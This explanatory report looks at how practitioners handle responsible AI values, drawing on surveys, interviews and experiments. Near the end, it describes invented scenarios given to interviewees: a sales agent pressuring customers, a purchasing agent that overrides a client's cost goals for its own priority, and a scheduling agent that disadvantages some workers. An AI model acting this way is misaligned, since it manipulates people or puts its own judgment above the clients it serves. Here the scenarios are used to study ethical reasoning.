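# Responsible AI in Daily Work: How Practitioners Handle Ethical Values

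## AI principles and the gap between them and daily work

Responsible AI is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems meet ethical values such as fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. It includes technical work, such as measuring whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another, and organisational work, such as deciding who can hold back a launch. Many organisations that build AI have written these values down as principles, which are general statements of what they say their AI will respect. Microsoft's six principles, which *Responsible AI* (2024) includes in its definition of the field, are accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. An engineer who reads them learns what the company says it cares about, but must still decide which records to train a model on,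 how large a difference between groups is tolerable, and whether a worrying test result justifies missing a deadline.

These decisions fall to practitioners, meaning everyone whose job shapes an AI system, including engineers, data scientists, designers, compliance staff and the product managers who decide what a product should do and when it ships. In *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'*, Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) also counted people who deploy, use or assess AI inside their organisations, and wrote that little research had looked at how practitioners handle ethical values at work. Some practitioners, called champions, promote responsible AI out of conviction or because it is their role, while non-champions encounter it only as a demand on top of their other work.

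### How an AI product comes about

Suppose a bank wants software to help it decide on loan applications. The team starts by defining the problem. Nobody can measure "a good borrower" directly, so the team picks a stand-in, perhaps whether a past customer missed three payments within two years. The team then gathers old loan records and chooses which facts about each customer to keep, but the records cover only people the bank has lent money to. To build the model, the team selects a type of algorithm and trains it, which means letting it adjust its internal numbers until its predictions match the records. The team then tests the model on records it held back, to see how often the model errs and for which applicants. At launch, the bank sets the score below which it refuses a loan and decides whether a loan officer may overrule the software. After launch, somebody should keep monitoring the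 results, because applicants and the economy change.

*The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) divides the work more finely, with separate stages for business development, design and prototyping. Under either division, teams don't follow the stages strictly in order, since they may have to return to the data or the definition of the problem after a bad test result. Early choices also limit what teams can fix later. For example, if missed payments are a poor measure of creditworthiness, a test that compares predictions with missed payments will not reveal the problem.

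A team building a product on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, may adapt a model that another company trained, using written instructions and its own documents. The team then can't see much of the data and model work, and testing is harder because the product can give countless different answers rather than a single score.

### The early guidelines

Many organizations published AI principles in the few years before 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. The researchers grouped the documents' terms under eleven values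 and counted how many documents mentioned each.

| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
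| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No value appeared in every document, but the five most common each appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues saw as an emerging convergence. These counts overstate the agreement. A document counted as supporting transparency whether it called on companies to publish their source code or only to explain a decision in plain words. The researchers found that the documents differed on what each value means, why it matters, who must follow it and how to achieve it. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers,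 institutions or the whole industry. For transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

Some of the recommendations also conflict. Gathering larger and more diverse datasets is a common remedy for bias, but privacy recommendations commonly call for giving people more control over their data. A team may be unable to do both, and Jobin and colleagues found that the documents did not make clear which principle should take priority. The documents were also not written mainly for the people who would have to choose. Twenty-seven addressed several audiences, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, and only three were aimed specifically at developers or designers beyond the issuing organisation.

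Organisations kept writing principles despite this. *Responsible AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, reports more than 160 sets.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The shared values closely resemble the four principles that medical ethics has used for decades (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance should not be reassuring, because principles work in medicine with the help of four things that AI development lacks: a common aim, a professional history, tested methods for applying principles, and accountability.

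Doctors and patients share a basic goal, the patient's health, and professional rules support it with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the other party's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells software for criminal sentencing or insurance owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, and the people the software scores may want the opposite of what the buyer wants. Balancing principles against each other therefore becomes a competition between interests, while in medicine it is closer to a joint search for what serves one person. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's well-being, whereas the rules for AI in 2019 were patchy.

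Medicine has also had a long time to work out what good conduct looks like. The American Medical Association issued its first code in 1847. Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States led to the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. The ACM and the IEEE, the two large associations for computing and engineering, have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt found them short and theoretical. Developers also may never learn how their design choices affected people, while doctors often see what their decisions did to patients.

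The lack of tested methods affects daily work most directly. To apply a principle, somebody must turn it into a more specific norm, and then into a requirement that a system can meet. At the bank, "treat applicants fairly" might become "people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan regardless of sex", which might then become a requirement that approval rates for creditworthy men and creditworthy women differ by no more than two percentage points. Another team could start from the same principle and require equal approval rates for all male and all female applicants. The principle alone cannot show which team is right. Mittelstadt's central claim is that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about the norms and requirements they derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and licensing boards to help with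 this. Methods for building values into technology also exist, but researchers had tried them mostly at universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. An engineer expelled by the ACM can usually keep working, because most countries don't require a licence for the job. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

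That evidence is the strongest part of the case, though most of it comes from outside computing. The rest is an argument by analogy with medicine. It gives good reason to doubt that published principles will change conduct on their own, but much less reason to think they are useless. Mittelstadt also concedes that medicine's own record with principles is mixed. Since 2019, the European Union has adopted an AI Act, which places duties on organisations that supply or use certain systems. The Act narrows the difference in accountability, but it does not make developers a licensed profession or give them a common aim with the people their systems affect.

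Mittelstadt's proposals included licensing developers of high-risk systems and shifting attention from the ethics of individuals to the ethics of businesses. He also proposed opening commercial development to outside researchers, so that they could study real cases and build up precedents from them.

### The principles-to-practice gap

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) examined what is still called the principles-to-practice gap, the difference between the values an organisation states and what its staff do when they build a system. They offered five explanations for it, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools.

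Having too many tools may be part of the problem. Hladikova and colleagues describe a first "moment" of AI ethics, which produced principles, and a second, in which researchers tried to move "from what to how" by supplying methods and software. One typology from the second moment matched 106 methods and tools to principles and stages of development, and its compilers judged the vast majority severely limited in usability. Hladikova and colleagues want a third moment, with tools that fit particular industries, but the intended users are hard to reach. When they tested such a tool, they sent a survey to 40 autonomous-driving companies and received nine responses.

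Critics of the word "gap" include Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), who argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people also work out what a principle means while building a system. The term is still useful for comparing stated principles with conduct. Conduct is harder to observe because it requires access to a company's staff, while anyone can read the company's principles on its website.

### How little research looks at daily practice

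Research on AI safety has mostly studied models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyzed 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics. About 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in actual use, and 0.4% audited a system. Studies of practitioners can make up only part of that 1%, because it also includes studies of users and affected communities.

Practical obstacles, more than lack of interest, seem to limit research with people in AI safety and ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in the field and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that research with people produces valuable evidence, and they named time, funding and access to participants as the leading obstacles. Those with a technical background tended to value such work less. Agreement may be weaker in the field at large, because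 the study recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI. Employers are a further obstacle to studying practitioners. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) discusses the difficulties of research on the AI industry and what companies could do to reduce them.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (June 2026) still described studies of how practitioners resolve ethical problems as few, and cited a 2024 review of 38 empirical studies of practitioners' views. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, found 161 empirical studies. The yearly count rose from two in 2019 and 11 in 2020 to 49 in 2024, with another 21 in 2025 by August, when their search ended. The literature is growing fast but lacks variety of method.

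Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. They also searched broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, reading only the first 300 results for each query, and then followed citations in both directions until nothing new turned up. They included only peer-reviewed papers that concerned AI practice in industry and used an empirical method with participants. These rules exclude studies that deal only with public-sector developers, as well as companies' case studies of their own systems without evidence from participants.

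Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. The interview studies averaged 27 participants and the workshops 12. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their own work and asks questions as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. The corpus also contains some ethnographies, in which a researcher spends a long time inside an organisation, but Deng and colleagues don't say how many.

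### What this evidence can and cannot show

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews with people who probe language models for failures, gives a fair defence of interviews as a method. Interviews reveal the reasons and trade-offs behind a choice, which an observer may not see, and researchers can use them where an observer would not be allowed. Observation is better at catching habits so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them.

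When people at unconnected companies describe the same obstacle, it is reasonable to believe that it exists and that they understand it roughly as they describe it. It remains unclear how common the obstacle is or whether anything changed in the product. A manager who reports that the team tests for fairness may be describing the official process, or the one project where it went well. People who agree to an hour-long interview about responsible AI probably also care about it more than their colleagues do. It is hard to know which way this biases the results, because they may describe a more conscientious workplace than most, but they are also the most likely to notice its failings.

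Numbers that sound like prevalence need the same caution. Deng and colleagues write more than once that over 120 papers report some difficulty, but this count does not show how common difficulties are among practitioners, since researchers who ask about difficulties will tend to hear about some. Most claims of change over time compare early studies with later studies of different people, so differences between participants may explain part of any trend. A study by Emmanuelle Vaast, based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, is a valuable exception. The collection includes only two controlled experiments, so claims that a given tool or course improves practice rest largely on users' opinions of it.

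The samples are mostly Western, and only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review puts the United States' share at about 80% in one passage and about 38% in another, so neither figure is reliable. It also reports a standard deviation of 25.79 for the size of interview studies, which is impossible if, as stated, every study had between 12 and 55 participants. These errors don't undermine the broad picture of a literature based on interviews, but they are a reason to treat the more detailed numbers as approximate.

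Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI and publishes its own principles, and all nine have written papers that meet the criteria for the corpus. They therefore know the field well, but they are also partly summarising their own work, and the 45 papers they began the search with reflect what they had already read. Their judgement that industry practice has improved in several respects involves more interpretation than their counts, which other researchers can repeat, so it deserves more caution.

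Perhaps the most serious limit, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the studies concern predictive systems like the bank's, which classify or score. It is unclear whether the findings hold for generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. More recent work has begun to examine generative products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher joined a development team and followed how developers and teaching experts decided what counted as good performance.

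*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), another study from just after the review's cut-off, suggests what closer contact with practitioners can add. The researchers set out to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audit processes for responsible AI. They sat in on governance and project meetings, talked with developers one to one, and formally interviewed two champions and three data scientists. They found that many practitioners felt little connection to the tools and resisted using them. This was a bigger problem than the state of the tools themselves, and the researchers might well have missed it if they had interviewed only the two champions.

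## Noticing that a technical decision raises an ethical question

Practitioners must notice an ethical problem before they can weigh fairness against accuracy, choose a test for bias or object to a launch. This means recognising that a choice that looks technical, such as which database column a model should predict, also affects how the system will treat people. Practitioners often miss this step, and there is little record of when they do, because a team that sees no ethical question has no reason to write one down.

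### Ethical choices in the target variable

Some of the choices that are hardest to recognise as ethical come at the start. A team has to pick a target variable, which is what its model will predict. This is usually a proxy, or stand-in, like missed payments at the bank. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants software to find good sales staff and decides to predict sales figures because they are easy to monitor.

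They describe three ways such a choice can make a system unfair. The employer may pick a quality that is more common in one group than in another, when a different target would have served the business just as well with less disparity. The records may also measure the quality less accurately for some groups. Arrests, for example, are a racially biased record of crime. Finally, the available data may predict the target less well for some groups, so the model makes more mistakes about them.

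One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company for six months in 2017. Their main case is a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted better leads, and the business staff agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team lacked the data to do this.

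The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team defined a good lead as someone with a score above 500. The models did little better than random guessing, partly because many people's scores were in the 476 to 525 range, which included the threshold. CarCorp eventually halted the project.

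The switch to credit scores had a sound practical reason, but it also changed who could benefit. Matching would have given most people a chance of reaching a dealer, while a threshold of 500 could have excluded everyone who scored below it. Matching was not clearly fairer, though, because it would have repeated any biases in the dealers' past decisions, and the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually turned away. Passi and Barocas report that the staff "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications" of their systems. The available data, the cost of buying more and the difficulty of prediction influenced the project far more than anyone's ethical commitments.

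The study covers a single project that never launched, and the ethical analysis is the researchers' own. It is still unusually good evidence about how practitioners notice ethical questions, because a researcher inside the company could see which questions never came up.

More recent interviews suggest that data scientists do question their targets, but are stricter about whether a model can predict the target than about whether the target is the right one. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, about half of whom worked wholly or partly in universities. The participants were flexible about validity, meaning whether the target captures what it is meant to, but several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One required a score of at least 0.7 on a common measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is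 perfect. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function after finding heart disease hard to predict. That project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant would have been more cautious in a clinic. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about performance because a single number can summarize it, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

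A flaw in a model's target or data may be less obvious than a poor performance score. One participant built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results well, but the participant then realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, so the model might fail on the clinic's other patients. The team found no remedy and dropped the project. Another participant measured students' "academic work ethic" by comparing their grades with what their test scores predicted. The measure was consistent with later graduation rates, but a student who works night shifts may also get lower grades than predicted, and the university would then label that student lazy.

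Practitioners get little help at this stage. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed to help teams choose a target, since most tools are built for teams that have already chosen one. Employers may not expect developers to ask ethical questions either. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that AI developers are central to the business but marginalised as moral agents, and that the market lets them be "unthinking" about their responsibilities. This is a moral argument, not a measurement, but it fits what happened at CarCorp, where the discussion was about data and dealers.

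### Awareness since 2019

Awareness of responsible AI has probably risen since the CarCorp project. In the review by Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often described developers who had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because of data protection laws. In later studies, even people with no responsible AI role could usually explain why it matters. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 also describe teams that look for bias in their data, and for likely harm to marginalised groups, while still formulating the problem.

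The survey evidence that practitioners have become more concerned about fairness is weaker than it looks. Oldfield and colleagues compared their 2024 survey with one Holstein and colleagues reported in 2019, and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important. They interpreted this as a general move among practitioners to prioritise fairness, but acknowledged that the two surveys differed in design and sampling. The later survey would show the same increase if it had happened to attract more people interested in fairness. Two other 2024 surveys, by Akbar and colleagues and by Bughin, found broad agreement that companies had responsible AI policies. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives, who probably know more about their company's policies than its engineers do.

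Repeat interviews avoid part of this problem. In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) reports on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part in both rounds and, regardless of their own experience with AI ethics, felt that people around them had come to treat it as more important. But those who agreed to a second interview may have cared more about the subject than those who dropped out. They were also describing a change in general attitudes, which a person can sense without noticing anything new in their own project.

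Which ethical questions practitioners notice seems to depend heavily on the issues laws and the news already cover. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that asked practitioners to rank values. European practitioners often said they had learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law, while those in the United States and Britain more often mentioned company policies and public debate. Individuals also differ. For example, developers of anti-trafficking software notice different harms in the same data.

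Comparisons of awareness between countries need care. Di (2023) found that American practitioners worried about big data reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues interpret this as low awareness among the Chinese practitioners, but those practitioners may have considered the same question and reached a more hopeful answer.

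### Awareness, knowledge and priority

Deng and colleagues distinguish between awareness (recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation), knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitudes (how much people value it against competing aims such as speed). An analyst at the bank may be aware that a loan model could disadvantage women and try to prevent this by deleting the column for applicants' sex, much as participants in one of the reviewed studies did. But a model can often infer sex from other facts, such as occupation or part-time work, so the analyst also needs knowledge. Even an analyst who knows a better method may not get the extra week it would take if speed takes priority.

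Noticing is also more specific than awareness. A survey question about whether fairness is important measures agreement with a general statement, and many people who agree may not connect it to the model they are building. A study at Carnegie Mellon University directly examined this problem.

### Data scientists who saw no concerns

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, the researchers spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at the technology organisation they were advising. Its governance team wrote templates and training materials, coached data scientists and followed up on their progress. In the project meetings this team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing.

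One data scientist filling in a system design template completed only the section on data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist whether the project raised any responsible AI concerns. The data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

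Such a quick answer is a warning sign. A project may have no serious ethical problems, but a team can't know this without considering who could be harmed. Forms left partly blank or filled in after the decisions were made are similar signs. Lack of time causes some box-ticking, but these data scientists also doubted there was anything to find. The researchers suspect news coverage contributed to this doubt. Most stories about unfair AI concern race and gender, so people whose projects involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to worry about and overlook privacy, safety or bias against other groups.

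The researchers were not allowed to record the meetings, so they relied on notes, and they saw little of the daily work between meetings. They studied only one organisation, though they had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere. Their observations show that this behaviour can persist when an organisation provides templates, training and personal help, but not how common it is.

### Stories designed to hold attention

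The researchers then tried to get non-champions to look harder by using "sticky stories", short invented stories about harm caused by the practitioner's own system. The name comes from *Made to Stick*, a book about why some ideas are memorable. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The team need not have intended to discriminate, since giving priority to busy lifts sounds like ordinary efficiency.

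The researchers wanted each story to be surprising enough to disturb the reader's assumptions and to describe particular people and events. The harm should be severe and relevant to the reader's own work. Together, the stories should cover different kinds of harm and different people.

A single request to a language model did not reliably produce such stories, so the researchers built a longer process:

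1. The practitioner describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The software combines a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities, with a list of affected people that the language model generates. The model has to include people a team might forget. For a film recommendation system, these might be the producers whose income depends on it.
3. The model adds characteristics such as age or ethnicity and writes a story for each combination of harm and person. It then tries again, using its earlier stories as examples of what to avoid, so that the new ones are less predictable.
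4. The software groups similar stories together and samples from the smallest groups, which are the most likely to contain something unusual.
5. The model makes these stories more concrete and severe, while a second model checks them and can send them back for revision.
6. The model picks the two stories with the most severe and widespread harm.

The researchers compared 120 of these stories with 120 plain ones that the same language model wrote from a single, simple request. The model also did most of the judging, after the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. It rated 78% of the sticky stories and 35% of the plain ones as surprising. It rated all of the sticky stories as concrete, but fewer than 2% of the plain ones. Slightly fewer of the sticky stories were rated relevant (89%, compared with 98% of the plain ones), because some were so dramatic that they were hard to relate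 to.

### The experiment with 29 practitioners

To attract people with little interest in responsible AI, the researchers advertised a study of machine learning evaluation and screened out applicants who expressed strong interest in responsible AI. Five of the 29 participants whose results they analysed still turned out to be champions of responsible AI.

Each participant looked for possible harms in a project of their own, using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template in random order. One section dealt with access to resources and opportunities, and the other with stereotyping, demeaning and erasing people. Everyone completed their first section without stories. For the second, the tool showed some participants two sticky stories and the others two plain stories of similar length.

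| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first section | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants with sticky stories spent, on average, twice as long on the second section as those with plain ones. (The paper's introduction gives a tenfold difference, which these averages don't support.) They also added more than four times as many new categories of harm. Both differences remained statistically significant when the researchers controlled for participants' experience, prior attitudes and results on the first section.

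The fourfold figure overstates the effect, because the sticky-story group had found fewer categories in the first section and so had more left to add. Over both sections, that group averaged about 2.2 categories and the other group about 1.5, which is still a worthwhile gain from reading two short stories. The time figures are harder to interpret because they include reading time, and participants could ask for more stories. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories.

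Participants thought aloud as they worked, and two researchers coded the transcripts for signs of reflection. Of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had read sticky stories. This is weak evidence of reflection, since the researchers had designed those stories to surprise. Stronger evidence is that only readers of sticky stories questioned their own assumptions or considered the system from several people's points of view. Some readers of plain stories skimmed them or tried to copy them into the form as their answer, which no reader of sticky stories did.

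One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and spent two minutes on the first section without listing any harms. The participant at first found the sticky stories "very implausible" but came to recognise through them that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. The obstacle was partly vocabulary, because the participant had thought of such things as problems with the tool and had not known they could count as responsible AI.

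Any lasting effect is uncertain. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or adding expert review. The three who had read plain stories reported less. Those who had changed something may have been more likely to answer, and nobody checked their accounts. The researchers treat the experiment as evidence of short-term engagement only.

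It is also unclear which quality of the stories made the difference. Almost none of the plain stories were concrete, so simply asking for named people and specific events might have achieved much of the effect. The researchers suggest testing the qualities separately.

More seriously, the stories could distort how people judge risk. The researchers chose severe harms partly because evidence shows that strong emotions influence these judgements, but a vivid story can also make an unlikely harm seem probable. A bank's team might spend its time on a dramatic story about one ruined family and neglect a small error that affects thousands of applicants. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers counted the harms and assessed their variety but didn't measure how likely or important they were. Teams could reduce the danger by using stories only to look for more possible harms, then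 separately estimating how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect.

### Moral exercises

In another approach, participants are asked to find the harms themselves and pay attention to what others have found. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, adapted this from how early monastic communities made decisions. They ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 participants at a workshop on AI ethics, and 15 students at a German university.

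The company was already testing a virtual assistant that answered questions from internal documents, and its staff considered this tool in the half-day session. Each person listed possible risks and recommendations and chose the most important of each. They sat in a circle and read their choices aloud without explanation while the others took notes. Each person then picked one recommendation by somebody else, and small groups drew up shortlists. The rule against commenting was meant to stop confident speakers from dominating and to make people listen instead of preparing a reply.

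The staff noticed problems that a technical test of the assistant could easily miss. Some feared that people would talk to each other less, or would avoid asking questions because they thought the company was monitoring them. Others pointed out that the assistant might use outdated versions of a document. The company used a report of the session to develop the assistant further. In a questionnaire, the staff gave the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness.

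The other two pilots were shorter, at 90 minutes, and used invented tutoring systems. The workshop participants, who knew the field well, often fell back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest that the case felt theoretical to them, whereas the company's staff were discussing a tool they might have to use. If so, a personal stake in a system may help people notice harm more than familiarity with AI ethics does. Working in groups may have drawbacks. In the student pilot, one student would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on common concerns such as data privacy. Some company staff also worried about speaking in front of senior colleagues, and one participant suggested making the answers anonymous.

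These pilots are much weaker evidence than the experiment with stories. They had no comparison group and did not measure what participants noticed before and after the sessions. The researchers also moderated the sessions themselves, and the high scores from 13 people may mostly reflect how much they enjoyed taking part.

In both the pilots and the experiment, someone set aside time and asked participants to look for harms. Practitioners rarely get such a prompt in daily work, and at CarCorp nobody raised the ethical question when the team replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores. Researchers could better test either method by following participants back to their projects and recording whether they raise ethical questions unprompted when a target or dataset changes.

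## Weighing values and deciding who is responsible

A practitioner who notices an ethical question often finds that two values conflict. To check whether its loan model treats women fairly, the bank may have to record applicants' sex, which reduces their privacy. Correcting an unfair difference may then make the model's predictions less accurate. Somebody has to decide how much of one value to give up for another, and somebody has to be responsible for the result. Studies suggest that practitioners care about ethical values but often reason from law, customers' wishes and technical limits instead. Many also think the final decision belongs to somebody else.

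### How practitioners and the public rank values

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the United States: 743 people representative of the general population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They excluded respondents who failed more than one attention check, which left 516, 607 and 140 responses to analyse.

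Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values. The list included performance, because developers often judge models by it. Respondents then rated individual values in four settings: a bank predicting who will repay a loan, a clinic predicting disease, a company targeting advertisements and a service recommending films. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflict.

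When asked to pick five values, 76% of the public picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. But when they rated values one at a time, practitioners gave most of them, including fairness, slightly lower ratings than the public did. These results are compatible because picking five values shows which ones a person puts above the others, while rating them shows how much the person cares about each. Reporting only one result can make practitioners look either more or less concerned about fairness than the public.

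The gaps in the ratings were small. The largest was for accountability, where practitioners scored 0.10 below a public baseline of 0.82 after the researchers controlled for demographics, political views and experience. The gap for fairness was about 0.06.

When values conflicted, all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. They disagreed most about fairness and performance, on which the public split almost evenly. The setting mattered a great deal here. Respondents tended to favour fairness at the bank and in advertising, but performance at the clinic and the film service. Practitioners chose fairness more often than the public, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers added their controls. Politics accounts for part of it, since 52% of the practitioners and 26% of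 the public described themselves as liberal, and liberal respondents favoured fairness more. (The paper's text and its regression table contradict each other on which way crowdworkers leaned, so that result is unreliable.)

Privacy led in the surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed. This is closer to the results when people chose directly between two values than when they picked five, a task in which fairness did comparatively well among practitioners. The rank of a value such as fairness or transparency therefore seems to depend partly on the format of the survey question.

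The practitioners were also a weak sample of their profession. Of the 175, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and the researchers relied on these respondents' own descriptions of their work. A person's job is a poor guide to their priorities. All the characteristics in the analysis, together with the setting, explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in answers about conflicts.

Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that developers should do whatever most people prefer. They suggest that guidelines could instead have practitioners justify choices that go against widely held priorities. Most respondents put privacy ahead of performance in every setting, so a bank team that wanted more sensitive data for a small gain in accuracy would have to explain why the gain was worth it.

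### Three ways of reasoning about AI agents

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) looked for the reasons behind people's choices between values, which survey answers alone don't show. They held 30-minute interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal with little human supervision. Each participant discussed three invented scenarios, split into ten parts so that the researchers could add complications one at a time. In one scenario, a sales agent pressures customers with aggressive but legal tactics. In another, a purchasing agent raises a client's costs by favouring suppliers with lower emissions, and the client thinks this is a bug. In the third, an agent assigns jobs to workers.

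Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh the 12 values from the earlier survey, but most participants rarely mentioned them. They reasoned instead from legal standards, company policy and the business practices of their own roles. This is more striking because the interview script opened with an explanation that the scenarios were about ethics and touched on those values, a much stronger prompt than participants would get in an ordinary project meeting.

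The researchers sorted the reasoning into three frameworks:

- **Customer-centric:** People see AI as a neutral tool. The supplier should provide a lawful, trustworthy product, and the customer decides how to use it. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- **Design-centric:** People look for technical safeguards, human oversight and compliance with the company's responsible AI policy. Another software engineer wanted the agent to make suggestions and a human to make the final decision.
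- **Ethics-centric:** People appeal openly to morality or the good of society, and ask for more than law or policy requires. One product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

The scheduling scenario shows how far these can diverge. The agent assigns field jobs based on workers' past performance, location and availability. Some workers get more jobs, which may improve their records and bring them still more. An engineer could correct this, but the schedule would become less efficient. The table illustrates plausible answers under each framework as the scenario develops. These answers did not come from participants.

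| What the team learns | Customer-centric | Design-centric | Ethics-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs may concentrate on a few workers | Offer the correction as a setting and let each customer choose | Monitor the concentration and build in a limit | Give every worker a fair chance to build a record, even at some cost in efficiency |
| Customers use the assignments to decide bonuses, promotions and dismissals | Leave this to the customer if it is lawful | Require a manager to review the evidence before any such decision | Object to people losing pay over a record that the agent helped to create |
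| The agent favours men, younger workers and people without children | Check discrimination law and warn customers | Test for differences between groups and change the inputs | Stop the practice whether or not the law forbids it |
| Workers complain to the press, though the agent passed every review | Explain the product and protect customers' trust | Find out why the reviews missed the problem | Put the harm right, as the team should have done before the publicity |

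Each approach has a weakness here. Leaving the choice to customers gives the workers little protection, because customers benefit from the efficient schedule. A design-centric team still has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and fairness metrics can conflict. An ethics-centric objection may be right but leave an engineer unsure what to change.

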